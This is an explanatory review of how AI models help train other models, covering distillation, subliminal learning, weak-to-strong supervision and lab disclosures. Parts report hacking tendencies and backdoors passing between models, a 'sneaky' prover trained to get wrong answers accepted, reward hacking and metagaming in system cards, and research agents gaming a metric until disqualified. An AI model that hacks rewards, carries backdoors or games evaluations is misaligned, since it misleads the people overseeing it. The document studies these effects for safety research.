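| Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B | DeepSeek-V3.2 671B | Writing mathematics solutions | Older but larger |
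| Motif 3 314B | Preliminary Motif 3 | Finding mistakes | Older, same model |

This table lists only the models that helped directly. A model's text can also reach another company's model through a public dataset, without either company planning it. About 70% of Motif 3's 12.5 trillion pretraining tokens came from data that NVIDIA published, including the legal and factual collections that Qwen3 models helped write. Motif Technologies filtered some of NVIDIA's data further, so the exact share that Qwen3 wrote is unclear.

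### Faults that developers can see

When a model learns from another model's answers, it can pick up habits along with skills. In the early rounds of Llama 3, Meta found too many emojis and exclamation marks in the data. The models also apologized too much, so Meta looked for overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and reduced their share of the data.

NVIDIA collected records of AI agents fixing real software problems, and found many that completed the task in ways it didn't want Ultra to copy. Checking only whether the final program worked would not have caught these. NVIDIA used simple rules to remove records in which the agent edited code without ever testing it, left debugging commands in the finished program, or kept switching between edits and tests without making progress.

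Training on an earlier model's outputs can pass on unwanted habits along with useful skills. When DeepSeek fine-tuned V2.5 on data from its specialist reasoning models, accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, but the average answer became about twice as long. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the original reasoning data as accurate but prone to overthinking and poor formatting. DeepSeek had to balance accuracy against length when it trained V3.

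Factual errors are another risk. Meta took passages from the pretraining data, had Llama 3 write questions about them, and then had it answer each question several times without seeing the passage. Llama 3 then graded the answers against the passage. Where the answers were informative but consistently wrong, Meta trained the model to decline the question. This works because the model that generates the answers and the model trained on the refusals are built on the same pretrained model, so they have much the same gaps in knowledge. A better-informed successor trained on the same refusals might learn to decline questions it could answer correctly.

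### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All of these filters look for something a person or program can recognize in the text. Researchers have found that some traits can pass from one model to another through text with no visible connection to them, an effect they call subliminal learning. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported it in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment:

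1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats.
2. They have it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982".
3. They fine-tune a student model on the numbers alone.
4. They ask the student what its favorite animal is.

The student sometimes answers "cat", and may reply in the teacher's style with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a 7B Qwen2.5 model. Other researchers later found it in a 4B Gemma 3 model.

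*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the effect does not appear when teacher and student come from different starting models. A shared origin probably matters because copies of one model store information in much the same way, so training the student to predict the teacher's numbers also makes it behave more like the teacher in other ways.

This condition makes some production pipelines more exposed than others. Llama 3's training rounds most closely resemble the experiments, because versions of one model repeatedly learned from one another. DeepSeek-V2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 are separate pretrained models of different sizes, so a hidden preference in V2.5 would be much less likely to reach V3 this way. The same applies when Nemotron 3 Ultra learns from Qwen3 or gpt-oss-120b. Visible mistakes in the text, however, can pass between any two models.

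Teachers can pass on harmful traits as well as harmless ones like a liking for cats. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a tendency to hack could pass from teacher to student in a chess environment where the model acts as an agent. The student hacked in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the same model without fine-tuning. The team also transferred backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear only when a particular trigger is present.

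In another test, the team used a skill that the student could not already have had. They created a small neural network with random parameters, so its outputs can't have been in the student's pretraining data, and trained the teacher to predict them. The student acquired some of this ability from unrelated data. Earlier demonstrations had mostly used traits that a simple prompt could also produce, so they left open whether the data merely brought out something already present in the student.

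Researchers disagree about how far these results apply to ordinary training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, developers who update all of a model's parameters have less reason to worry. The experiments on OpenAI's models can't settle the question, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

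Dubiński and colleagues also found, in several experiments, that transfer was stronger when they applied LoRA only to the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. It was also stronger when the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, rather than just the text. The second result matters for production because DeepSeek-V4 learns this way from more than ten specialist teachers that share its starting point.

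Testing a student for the teacher's exact trait may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teachers preferences for 30 colors and measured which colors their students came to prefer. Transfer was strong within groups of similar traits, so a student could acquire a preference related to the teacher's without copying it exactly.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) offers a method for detecting and blocking a hidden trait without knowing in advance what it is. The method assumes that the teacher expresses the trait consistently across tasks. A backdoor may violate this assumption because it appears only under certain conditions, and the researchers leave that case for future work. They tested the method only on a 7B Qwen2.5 model with LoRA.

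Most of these experiments also involve a single teacher and a single student, whereas Llama 3 went through six rounds. A trait might fade with each round as human preferences and other data counteract it, or it might accumulate if nobody checks for it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* lists whether traits persist over several rounds as a question for further research.

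## Can what a small model learned by reinforcement be passed to a larger one?

Earlier models usually pass on their skills through text they write. In 2026, several developers also used on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes text and a teacher model scores every token. They mostly used it to combine skills that separate copies of a model had learned by reinforcement learning. If the method also worked from a small model to a large one, developers could do the expensive reinforcement learning on the small model and transfer the result. Researchers have done this with students of up to 14B parameters, but none of the developers' reports discussed below documents it for a frontier model.

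### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

In ordinary distillation, the student gets little practice at continuing from its own mistakes, because the teacher's answers don't contain them. On-policy distillation avoids this problem:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. At each position in the answer, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

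At each position, the student minimizes this quantity:

reverse KL = sum over tokens v of p(v) × log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's. Reinforcement learning uses the same KL divergence to limit how far a policy moves, but now it measures the student's distance from the teacher. "Reverse" means the student's probabilities weight the sum. The penalty is therefore large when the student favors a token to which the teacher gives low probability, and small when the student gives little probability to some of the teacher's alternatives.

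A version that needs less computation uses only the token the student wrote, with log(q/p) as its reward. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.1, the reward is about −1.6. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher 0.6, the reward is about +1.1. This feedback is much more detailed than in reinforcement learning, which usually gives one score to a whole answer that may be thousands of tokens long.

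### How DeepSeek-V4 combines its experts

DeepSeek trained a separate expert for each of several fields, including mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following. For each expert, it fine-tuned the base model on examples from the field, then used reinforcement learning with rewards suited to that field. It also trained experts with different penalties for long answers, which gave the final model three levels of reasoning effort.

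A single student then learned from all of the experts by minimizing a weighted sum:

loss = w₁ × KL(student, expert 1) + w₂ × KL(student, expert 2) + …

The student learns mainly from the mathematics expert on mathematics problems and from the coding expert on programming tasks. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this stage entirely replaced one in the previous model's pipeline that used reinforcement learning to train a single model on a mixture of tasks.

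DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000, because the version that uses fewer resources gives noisy updates and often makes training unstable. Storing all those probabilities would take too much space, so DeepSeek saves the output of each teacher's last internal layer and recalculates the probabilities from it during training.

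These experts are better than the student at the tasks they supervise, so they are not weak supervisors in the sense that matters for safety research. The coding expert, for example, may be worse than the student at following instructions, but it supervises the student on coding. The student is also catching up with experts that learned from tests, answer keys and reward models.

### How large are the teachers?

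*DeepSeek-V4* doesn't give the experts' parameter counts where it describes this process. Since each expert began as the base model, they presumably have the same number of parameters as the student, which is 1.6 trillion for the larger V4 model.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* more explicitly describes how NVIDIA trained a 30B-parameter student using three teachers, all versions of the same model from different points in training. One had learned from a reward model trained on human preferences, and another had been through reinforcement learning on instruction following and several other tasks. The mathematics teacher was the oldest, from before any reinforcement learning. NVIDIA had found that later training could shorten the model's reasoning and make it worse at mathematics, so the older version could restore some of the lost ability.

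Of these cases, this one comes closest to a weaker model training a stronger one, because the mathematics teacher had less training than its student. The teacher was still chosen because it was better at mathematics. In a separate test on mathematics alone, on-policy distillation raised the score on the AIME 2025 competition from 89.9 to 92.0, about the teacher's level, within 30 steps. Reinforcement learning reached 91.0 after 25 steps.

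The difference was larger for chat. Distillation raised the student's score on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while reinforcement learning reached 80.7 after 160 steps. These comparisons leave out the training that produced the chat teacher, so they show that the transfer is fast but not that the whole process takes less compute.

Other reports from 2026 describe similar methods. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) combines the teacher's feedback on each token with a reward for the outcome, and its student matches or exceeds the best teacher in most fields. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialist teachers. Each prompt goes to only one, so adding specialists doesn't increase the teachers' computation during the merger. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), the specialists share the student's architecture, and the aim is a single model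 of the same size with all their skills.

Large teachers also train small students, which is called strong-to-weak distillation. The best-known example is Qwen3. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites Alibaba's use of models with up to 235B parameters to train 8B and 14B versions. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller case, in which five 4B document-reading specialists train one 0.8B student.

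| Student | Teachers | Teachers compared with student |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4, up to 1.6T | More than ten experts trained from the base model | Presumably the same size |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2, 30B | Three versions of the same model | Same size |
| OvisOCR3, 0.8B | Five 4B specialists | 5 times larger |
| Qwen3, 8B and 14B | Models as large as 235B | Up to 29 and 17 times larger |

Developers have a technical reason to use teachers that share the student's origin. *MOPD* (2026), which studies this way of merging specialists, finds that training is stable only with such teachers. The student's text may be unfamiliar to a teacher with a different origin, which would make that teacher's probabilities less useful as guidance. With a 30B Qwen3 student, the method closed 91% to 95% of the gap to the teacher in every field.

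### What the student fails to pick up

A student can match its teachers on the tasks used for training and still lose ability elsewhere. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on three sets of mathematics problems, then distilled each copy back into the original model. On easier tests, the students reached about 97% of their teachers' scores. On harder competition problems, they scored 8.6 percentage points below the original model.

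The teachers had lost even more, 11.4 points, so part of the students' loss came from them. But with a 32B teacher that was stronger on the hard problems too, the 8B student still ended about three points below its starting score on them. Combining broader training data with a capable teacher prevented the loss.

They also ran a more controlled experiment with a 100M-parameter model. The teacher learned by reinforcement to solve artificial problems with 11 to 14 steps, and the student learned from the teacher on the same problems. The student gained 93% to 96% of the teacher's improvement at those lengths, but only 76% to 86% on problems with 15 to 17 steps. Evidently, a model can learn things by reinforcement that help beyond its training problems and that distillation on the same problems doesn't fully transfer.

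### Transferring the change instead of the model

Using a weaker teacher also creates a more basic problem. The reverse KL is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so a student that is already better than the teacher will get worse if training succeeds. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a 7B reasoning model, whose score on AIME 2024 fell from 56.7% to about 50% after plain on-policy distillation from a 1.5B model that scored 51.3%.

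Their alternative, Direct-OPD, transfers only what reinforcement learning changed in the small model. It needs two copies of that model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after:

1. The large model writes an answer.
2. At each position, both copies of the small model give probabilities for the tokens that the large model considers most likely.
3. Each of these tokens gets a reward of log(probability after / probability before).
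4. Training makes the rewarded tokens more likely in the large model, while a KL penalty keeps it near its starting point.

If the small model gives a token a low probability both before and after reinforcement learning, the reward is close to zero. The large model therefore isn't penalized for an approach just because the small model rarely uses it.

The log-ratio can serve as a reward because reinforcement learning with a KL penalty ideally multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). Taking logarithms gives:

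log(after / before) = r/β − a constant for each prompt

The two copies of the small model therefore encode the reward that trained it, although the penalty strength β can't be recovered from them. The encoding is exact only if the small model was trained with such a penalty and reached the ideal result. In practice, the log-ratio is an approximation, because training stops short of that result and some developers leave out the penalty.

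For the large model, the ideal result is:

new probability ∝ old probability × (small model after / small model before)^(1/α)

The KL weight α controls how strongly the large model is held to its starting point. Suppose a question has only two possible answers and α is 1. Reinforcement learning raises the small model's probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.4, so its probability of the wrong one falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The large model starts at 0.6 for the right answer:

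| Answer | Small model before and after | Ratio | Large model before | Large model before × ratio | Large model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.2 → 0.4 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2/1.5 = 0.8 |
| Wrong | 0.8 → 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3/1.5 = 0.2 |

The large model reaches 0.8, twice the small model's final probability. Plain distillation would have pulled it down to 0.4. The large model would reach about 0.71 with α at 2 and about 0.91 with α at 0.5.

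If the large model had started as an exact copy of the small model before reinforcement learning, it would have ended at 0.4, like its teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point for teachers and students that share a starting point. In that case, transferring the change amounts to copying the teacher. DeepSeek does this when it merges its experts.

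The calculation does not depend on which answer is right, so if the small model had learned to exploit a flaw in its reward, the large model would presumably learn to favor the same exploit.

### What Direct-OPD achieved

Feng and colleagues used the same 1.5B teacher to train three students. After reinforcement learning, the teacher scored 51.3% on AIME 2024 and 37.5% on AIME 2025.

| Student | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
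|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% → 58.3% | 36.8% → 43.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7% → 63.1% | 40.5% → 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% → 77.6% | 65.6% → 68.8% |

The paper's headline result, a ten-point gain for Qwen3-1.7B, is the least relevant to whether weaker models can train stronger ones, because that student was barely larger than its teacher and started with lower scores. The 7B and 4B students started with higher scores than the teacher and still improved. Qwen3-4B, the most capable of the three, gained least on both tests. Its gain on AIME 2025 amounts to about one more correct answer, since AIME has only 30 problems a year.

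The transfer to Qwen3-1.7B took about four hours on eight A100 graphics processors, or 32 processor-hours, not counting the teacher's training. In a fuller comparison, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took 160 hours for a 1.5B model on 32 processors and 320 hours for a 7B one. Training the small model and transferring the result therefore used about half as much computation as training the large one directly, and gave better results for the same number of reinforcement learning steps. A developer would save more by reusing the small model's training for several students, since each further transfer needs only a short run.

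In another test, Feng and colleagues transferred what Qwen3-1.7B had learned in 100 steps of reinforcement learning to Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B then reached 63.5% on AIME 2025, the same score as with direct reinforcement learning.

The student and teacher could come from different model families. When they did, the student's most likely tokens continued to overlap relatively little with the teacher's, yet the student's scores improved. This fits the idea that the student learned from the change in the teacher's token probabilities instead of imitating the teacher.

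The reward became unreliable when the student generated text to which both copies of the small model assigned low probability, because a ratio of two tiny probabilities can be large without being meaningful. Feng and colleagues got their best results by training on only the first 2,000 tokens of each answer. Training on 6,000 tokens moved the student further in the teacher's direction but produced lower scores. They also adjusted the KL weight automatically during training, because the best value differed between pairs of models and a higher reward didn't reliably mean better answers.

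### Learning from the difference between two weak models

Direct-OPD uses the difference between two weak models to improve a stronger one, and the difference doesn't have to come from reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues developed a related method, W2S-OPD, which builds an artificial teacher from three models:

teacher's scores = large model's scores + α × (better small model's scores − worse small model's scores)

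Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities for the next token. Here a larger α gives the small models more influence, the opposite of its role in Direct-OPD. The large model then learns from the artificial teacher by on-policy distillation.

An 8B student trained using the contrast between a 4B model before and after reinforcement learning improved its average on four mathematics tests from 17.0% to 51.8%. The 4B teacher scored 48.8%, and plain distillation from it brought the student to 46.5%. On three programming tests, the student improved from 57.6% to 60.9%, slightly below the teacher's 61.5%.

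The teacher in this experiment was smaller than the student, but it had already learned to solve nearly three times as many of the mathematics problems. Yu and colleagues ran the student in a mode without extended reasoning, so some of its large gain may come from reasoning ability it already had in its other mode.

A stricter test used a 4B and a 0.6B parameter model, neither given extra training for the experiment. They averaged 14.9% and 1.7% in mathematics, both below the student's 17.0%, yet the student improved to 23.0%. In programming it gained only 1.2 points. The small models supplied only the direction in which the 4B model differs from the 0.6B one, with no correct answers. This is closer to weak supervision in the full sense than the reinforcement learning experiments, where the small model had learned from an answer key.

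A single 4B model can also provide the contrast if one copy gets a correct hint and the other a wrong one. This raised the student's mathematics average by 1.4 points. The method needs a reference solution for the hint, so the outside information comes from that solution, not from the weak model.

An earlier method, weak-to-strong preference optimization (WSPO), steered a stronger model using the change that alignment training had made in a small one. Feng and colleagues describe it as the closest prior work to theirs on weak-to-strong generalization.

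### Keeping the answer key

Both methods rely entirely on what the small models learned. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) instead continues to train the large model by ordinary reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and uses the small model only to speed up that training.

Each reinforcement learning step changes the large model's next-token scores in some direction. The OPRD method takes the part of that change that lies along the direction in which reinforcement learning moved the small model, and makes it 1.5 times as large. For example, if training against the answer key would change the scores by 3 along the small model's direction and 4 in another direction, OPRD changes them by 4.5 and 4 instead. A change of −3 along the small model's direction would become −4.5. The small model affects how far the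 large one moves, but the answer key determines whether it moves along the small model's direction or against it, so the large model isn't pulled back to the small one's level.

Park and colleagues compared several methods for using a 4B teacher to train an 8B student on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and text manipulation. The scores for trained students are averages over five points during training, so they reflect how fast a student learned as well as its final results.

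| Model or method | Average score |
|---|---|
| 8B student before training | 13.2 |
| 4B teacher | 44.0 |
| Direct-OPD | 37.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.4 |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 45.7 |
| Imitating the teacher's correct solutions | 48.6 |
| W2S-OPD | 49.2 |
| OPRD | 60.8 |

In Park and colleagues' comparison, Direct-OPD did worse than reinforcement learning alone, the opposite of what Feng and colleagues found. The two comparisons used different models and tasks, and Park and colleagues took their Direct-OPD settings from the original paper, although they knew the method is sensitive to its settings. They were also testing a competitor to their own method. The discrepancy still suggests that Direct-OPD needs careful tuning for each pair of models, which would use up some of the computation it saves.

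Imitating the teacher's correct solutions is a version of weak-to-strong reasoning, an earlier approach in which the small model writes worked solutions and researchers keep those with the right answer. Imitation beat reinforcement learning on the logic and text tasks but scored slightly lower in mathematics, at 45.4 against 46.6.

A teacher for OPRD doesn't have to be very good. One 4B teacher solved only 29% of a set of logic puzzles, yet its 8B student quickly reached about 88%. The method does need the student to get some answers right and some wrong, because if every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, there is no change for OPRD to enlarge.

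The researchers also tried a small-to-large version of DeepSeek's merging method, using four 4B specialists to train one 8B student. The student's average score during training was 58.8, compared with 47.7 for reinforcement learning on the same mixture of tasks and 44.7 for the specialists in their own fields. This is the most direct evidence that a developer could train specialists cheaply at a small size and combine them in a larger model. In all of the paper's main small-to-large tests, however, the small teacher started out more accurate than the large student, because only the teacher had been trained with reinforcement learning on the task.

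### From 14B to a frontier model

| Method | Small models | Large students |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-OPD | 1.5B and 1.7B | 1.7B to 7B |
| W2S-OPD | 0.6B and 4B | 8B |
| OPRD | 3B to 8B | 7B to 14B |

The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest student in these experiments. The students were at most about five times as large as the small models trained by reinforcement learning. With a wider gap, the large model would probably write more text that is unfamiliar to the small one, and Feng and colleagues found the reward least reliable on such text. Nobody has published a test of how quickly the benefit declines in a frontier-sized student.

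Weaker teachers can also help earlier, during pretraining. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) finds that a teacher with fewer parameters or less training can improve a stronger student that learns partly from the teacher and partly from the text itself. It points out that a frontier model's developer often has no better teacher than a model from the previous generation.

Researchers at ByteDance have worked on transfer from small models to large ones (Direct-OPD), as have researchers at Microsoft (W2S-OPD and OPRD). Their papers present experiments but don't describe how either company trains its products. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists five frontier pipelines that merge several teachers by on-policy distillation: MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2. The list doesn't include the teachers' sizes, so it doesn't show whether GLM-5 or Kimi K3 learned from a smaller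 teacher.

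## What do the closed laboratories disclose?

NVIDIA, DeepSeek, Meta and most other developers whose pipelines are easy to follow release their models' weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their flagship models private and describe the training much more briefly. They disclose that models make or check some of the training data, but seldom give enough detail to show whether those models were weaker than the one being trained. Their separately published research is more informative, particularly two experiments from 2026 in which Anthropic tried weak-to-strong supervision on its own Claude models.

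### What the current documents state

AI companies usually publish a system card or model card with each new model, mostly about how the finished model behaves in tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, has more than 200 pages, of which less than one describes the training data and process. Anthropic lists public internet text, public and private datasets, and "synthetic data generated by other models" as training data. It filtered the data by removing duplicates and by "classification", and uses crowd workers to choose between answers.

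Each of these phrases fits several different pipelines. The "other models" could be older Claude models, small specialists, or models more capable than Fable 5.1. The classification could come from a small network like the one Meta trained for Llama 3, or from a large model that reads every page. The small network is more likely, but that is only an inference from how much compute a large model would need to score trillions of tokens.

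Anthropic released the next version in November (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz reviewed the new system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and found no meaningful differences between its training section and those of earlier cards.

OpenAI gives one definite fact about the role of older models. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), prepared for the European Union's AI Act, states that the model is not a modified or fine-tuned version of an earlier one, so OpenAI didn't start from an older model's parameters. An older model could still have written some of the training text or graded some of the answers.

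In its safety overview, OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes at several stages, from the composition of the pretraining data to "our grading during reinforcement learning". People, programs and models can all grade answers, so this phrase doesn't establish that a model did the grading.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish more about how a model behaves towards its graders than about the graders themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers "verbalized metagaming", in which the model reasons about how its work will be graded or rewarded. Anthropic's card has sections on the model's awareness of graders and on reward hacking during training. A developer can report such behavior without revealing which model did the grading.

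In a passage reproduced in *Gemini 2.5*, a set of notes on that model's technical report, Google describes "leveraging the model itself" to help with data quality control in fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. If Gemini 2.5 checked its own training data, the helper was about as capable as the model being trained, but the phrase could also cover earlier or smaller versions.

The same notes are clearer about how stronger models help train weaker ones. Google trained the smaller Gemini 2.5 models, Flash and below, by distillation from a teacher model. To save storage, it kept the teacher's probabilities for only the most likely tokens at each position, whereas DeepSeek-V4 was trained on probabilities for all tokens.

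Google's later descriptions are shorter. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists the post-training data as instruction-tuning, reinforcement learning and human-preference data. Google (2026) uses almost the same words in its July summary of Gemini's training content. Developers usually train a reward model on human preferences, but the list doesn't show whether Gemini has a separate one or how large it is.

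### How this compares with open-weight reports

The difference is easiest to see where open and closed developers describe similar jobs:

| Job | Open-weight developer | Closed developer |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining text | Llama 3: an 82M classifier trained on Llama 2's judgments | Claude Fable 5.1: "classification" |
| Writing training data | DeepSeek-V3: its 236B predecessor wrote the non-reasoning answers | Claude Fable 5.1: "other models" |
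| Checking post-training data | Qwen3: an older 72B model removed unsuitable problems | Gemini 2.5: "the model itself" |
| Grading answers | Nemotron 3 Ultra: a 550B reward model | GPT-6 Astra: improved "grading" |

Closed developers confirm only that their training pipelines include a job for a helper model, while open-weight developers also name the helper, so readers can compare it with the model it helped train. Closed developers also rarely publish the size of their flagship models, so even the exact size of a reward model wouldn't show whether it was smaller than the policy.

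Standard questionnaires don't reveal whether a weaker model helped train a stronger one. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores companies on openness, asks whether a developer acquires data by "using models to generate new data". The project's definition includes ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, because people rank answers that a model wrote. Almost any chatbot developer could therefore truthfully answer yes, whatever the models' relative strength.

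Open-weight practice is also an unreliable guide to what the closed companies do. A company with a stronger unreleased model can use it as a teacher, which would make weak helpers less common than in the open reports. But when a company trains its most capable model so far, the only other models it has to help are weaker. The use of small quality classifiers is the easiest practice to extrapolate, because every developer that filters trillions of tokens faces similar costs. The relative size of reward models is harder to extrapolate, because open developers have used ones both smaller and larger than the policy.

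### OpenAI's weak verifier and the "universal verifier"

OpenAI followed its 2023 weak-to-strong experiments with *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), in which weak models helped to train strong ones to write solutions that weak models could easily check. The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other* identifies the prover, which writes the solutions, as a stronger GPT-4 model and the verifier as a much weaker one.

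The prover alternates between a helpful role, in which it writes a correct solution that the verifier should accept, and a "sneaky" role, in which it tries to get a wrong solution accepted. Training on the sneaky solutions helps the verifier catch persuasive mistakes.

In the prover-verifier game, the strong model has to make its reasoning simple enough for the weaker one to follow, whereas Burns and colleagues wanted a strong student to do better than its supervisor's labels. OpenAI found that the game also made solutions easier for people to evaluate, so the weak verifier served as a stand-in for a human reader.

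By July 2024, OpenAI had experimentally trained a strong language model using a much weaker verifier, but this does not show that the company used the method in a product.

Press reports in 2025 described a similar-sounding method at OpenAI, a "universal verifier," in which a language model researches another model's answers in various sources and then grades them. According to the reports, this method explains OpenAI's progress on tasks whose answers are hard to check, including its gold-medal result at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The reports left the technical details unclear.

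OpenAI's olympiad result made the idea of a universal verifier plausible because the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, which a proof-checking program such as Lean can't confirm. But *How Confident Are You, ChatGPT?*, a blog post about the result, gives reasons to doubt that a universal verifier was the key. It argues that uncertainty estimation and calibration (how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right) are more central to this line of research.

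Some reports also linked the verifier to GPT-5. In its system card for that model, OpenAI reports advances in writing and health, where programs can't easily check answers. A better grader could produce such gains, but so could better data or a stronger pretrained model.

Even if the reports are accurate, the universal verifier may not be a weak supervisor, because a grader that can search for sources and use more computation on each answer has advantages the policy lacks. In the 2024 experiment, by contrast, OpenAI chose a verifier much weaker than the prover, so the similar names are poor evidence that one project led to the other.

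### What Anthropic's agents did with weak labels

There is better evidence of a route from safety research towards production at Anthropic, where Wen and colleagues had AI agents search for better weak-to-strong training methods. The best method reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97, and several others also scored well:

| Method | How it uses the weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Internal probe and evolutionary search | Trusts labels more when they agree with a pattern in the strong model's activations | 0.93 |
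| Label correction | Combines each label with the strong model's own preference | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half that best fits the strong model's representations | 0.75 |
| Two-stage training | Starts with the most confident labels, then uses all of them | 0.68 |
| Adaptive smoothing | Softens the labels from which the model learns least | 0.62 |

Overlap density resembles Lang and colleagues' explanation of why a student can outperform its supervisor. One of its tests is whether examples close together in the strong model's representations have the same weak label. The method tends to discard an isolated label that conflicts with its neighbors, because such a label is more likely to be wrong.

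Some agents found ways to succeed without the weak supervisor. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it. On coding problems, another ran the programs against tests and got the right labels from the results. Anthropic disqualified these entries, but they show that a high PGR doesn't by itself prove that a model learned from weak supervision.

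Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports results on tasks the agents hadn't used to develop their methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics but only 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics and made coding performance worse.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4. It is described in the shorter account as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as label correction, so it wasn't the method that reached 0.97.

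Label correction relies on Bayes' rule. For a pair of answers A and B:

P(A is better | weak label) ∝ P(weak label | A is better) × prior(A is better)

The prior comes from the strong model's own preference between the answers, and the other factor depends on how often the weak supervisor makes mistakes. Suppose the supervisor chooses A 70% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when B is. On one pair it chooses A, while the strong model gives A only a 20% chance of being better:

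P(A is better) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.30

The corrected label therefore favors B. The method trains the strong model on these corrected labels, uses the model's new predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's mistakes, and repeats the process once.

The correction depends on the strong model having a clear preference. If its prior were 0.5, the same calculation would give A a probability of about 0.64, and the weak label would stand. Sonnet 4 had a similar problem, because its preferences were too slight to correct many labels. The trial brought a method from weak-to-strong research into Anthropic's production training system. However, the gain was within the noise, and there is no sign that the method improved a released Claude model.

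### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of unwanted behavior, such as deception and revealing private information. In most experiments, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and trained open models with 2B to 7B parameters. For each behavior, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They could train the small model for about 30 minutes per attempt and see its scores on three to five tests, but not the test questions.

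The researchers measured progress on each test with a formula that resembles PGR:

share of gap closed = (new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half of the gap to a perfect score of 1.0. PGR instead measures progress toward the score reached by training on correct labels.

The agents were much stronger than the models they trained, but a monitoring model rejected any method that used training data from the agents or from a larger model. Instead, 74% of the methods used the small model's own answers. The best method for each behavior closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary.

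These methods also helped models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had developed them on. Developers do something similar when they choose pretraining data by testing mixtures on small proxy models.

Capabilities fell more than the headline results suggest. The researchers rejected methods that significantly damaged general ability, but their check could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. All ten chosen methods lowered scores for following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

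In a final experiment, Chen and colleagues used the weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, as the researcher and gave it an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This version had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic gives a production model. Sonnet 5 was slightly weaker than Opus 4.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, scoring 156 to Opus 4.8's 158. The scores don't indicate which model has more parameters.

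Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It had to reduce all ten unwanted behaviors together, because fixing one can make another worse. The researchers measured the results with Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations to provoke bad behavior and a judge scores the responses. They rejected any dataset that made Opus refuse more harmless requests or become more aware that it was being tested.

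After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best dataset closed 65% of the early model's gap to a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%, so by this measure Sonnet 5's data produced about 90% of the improvement that full training did.

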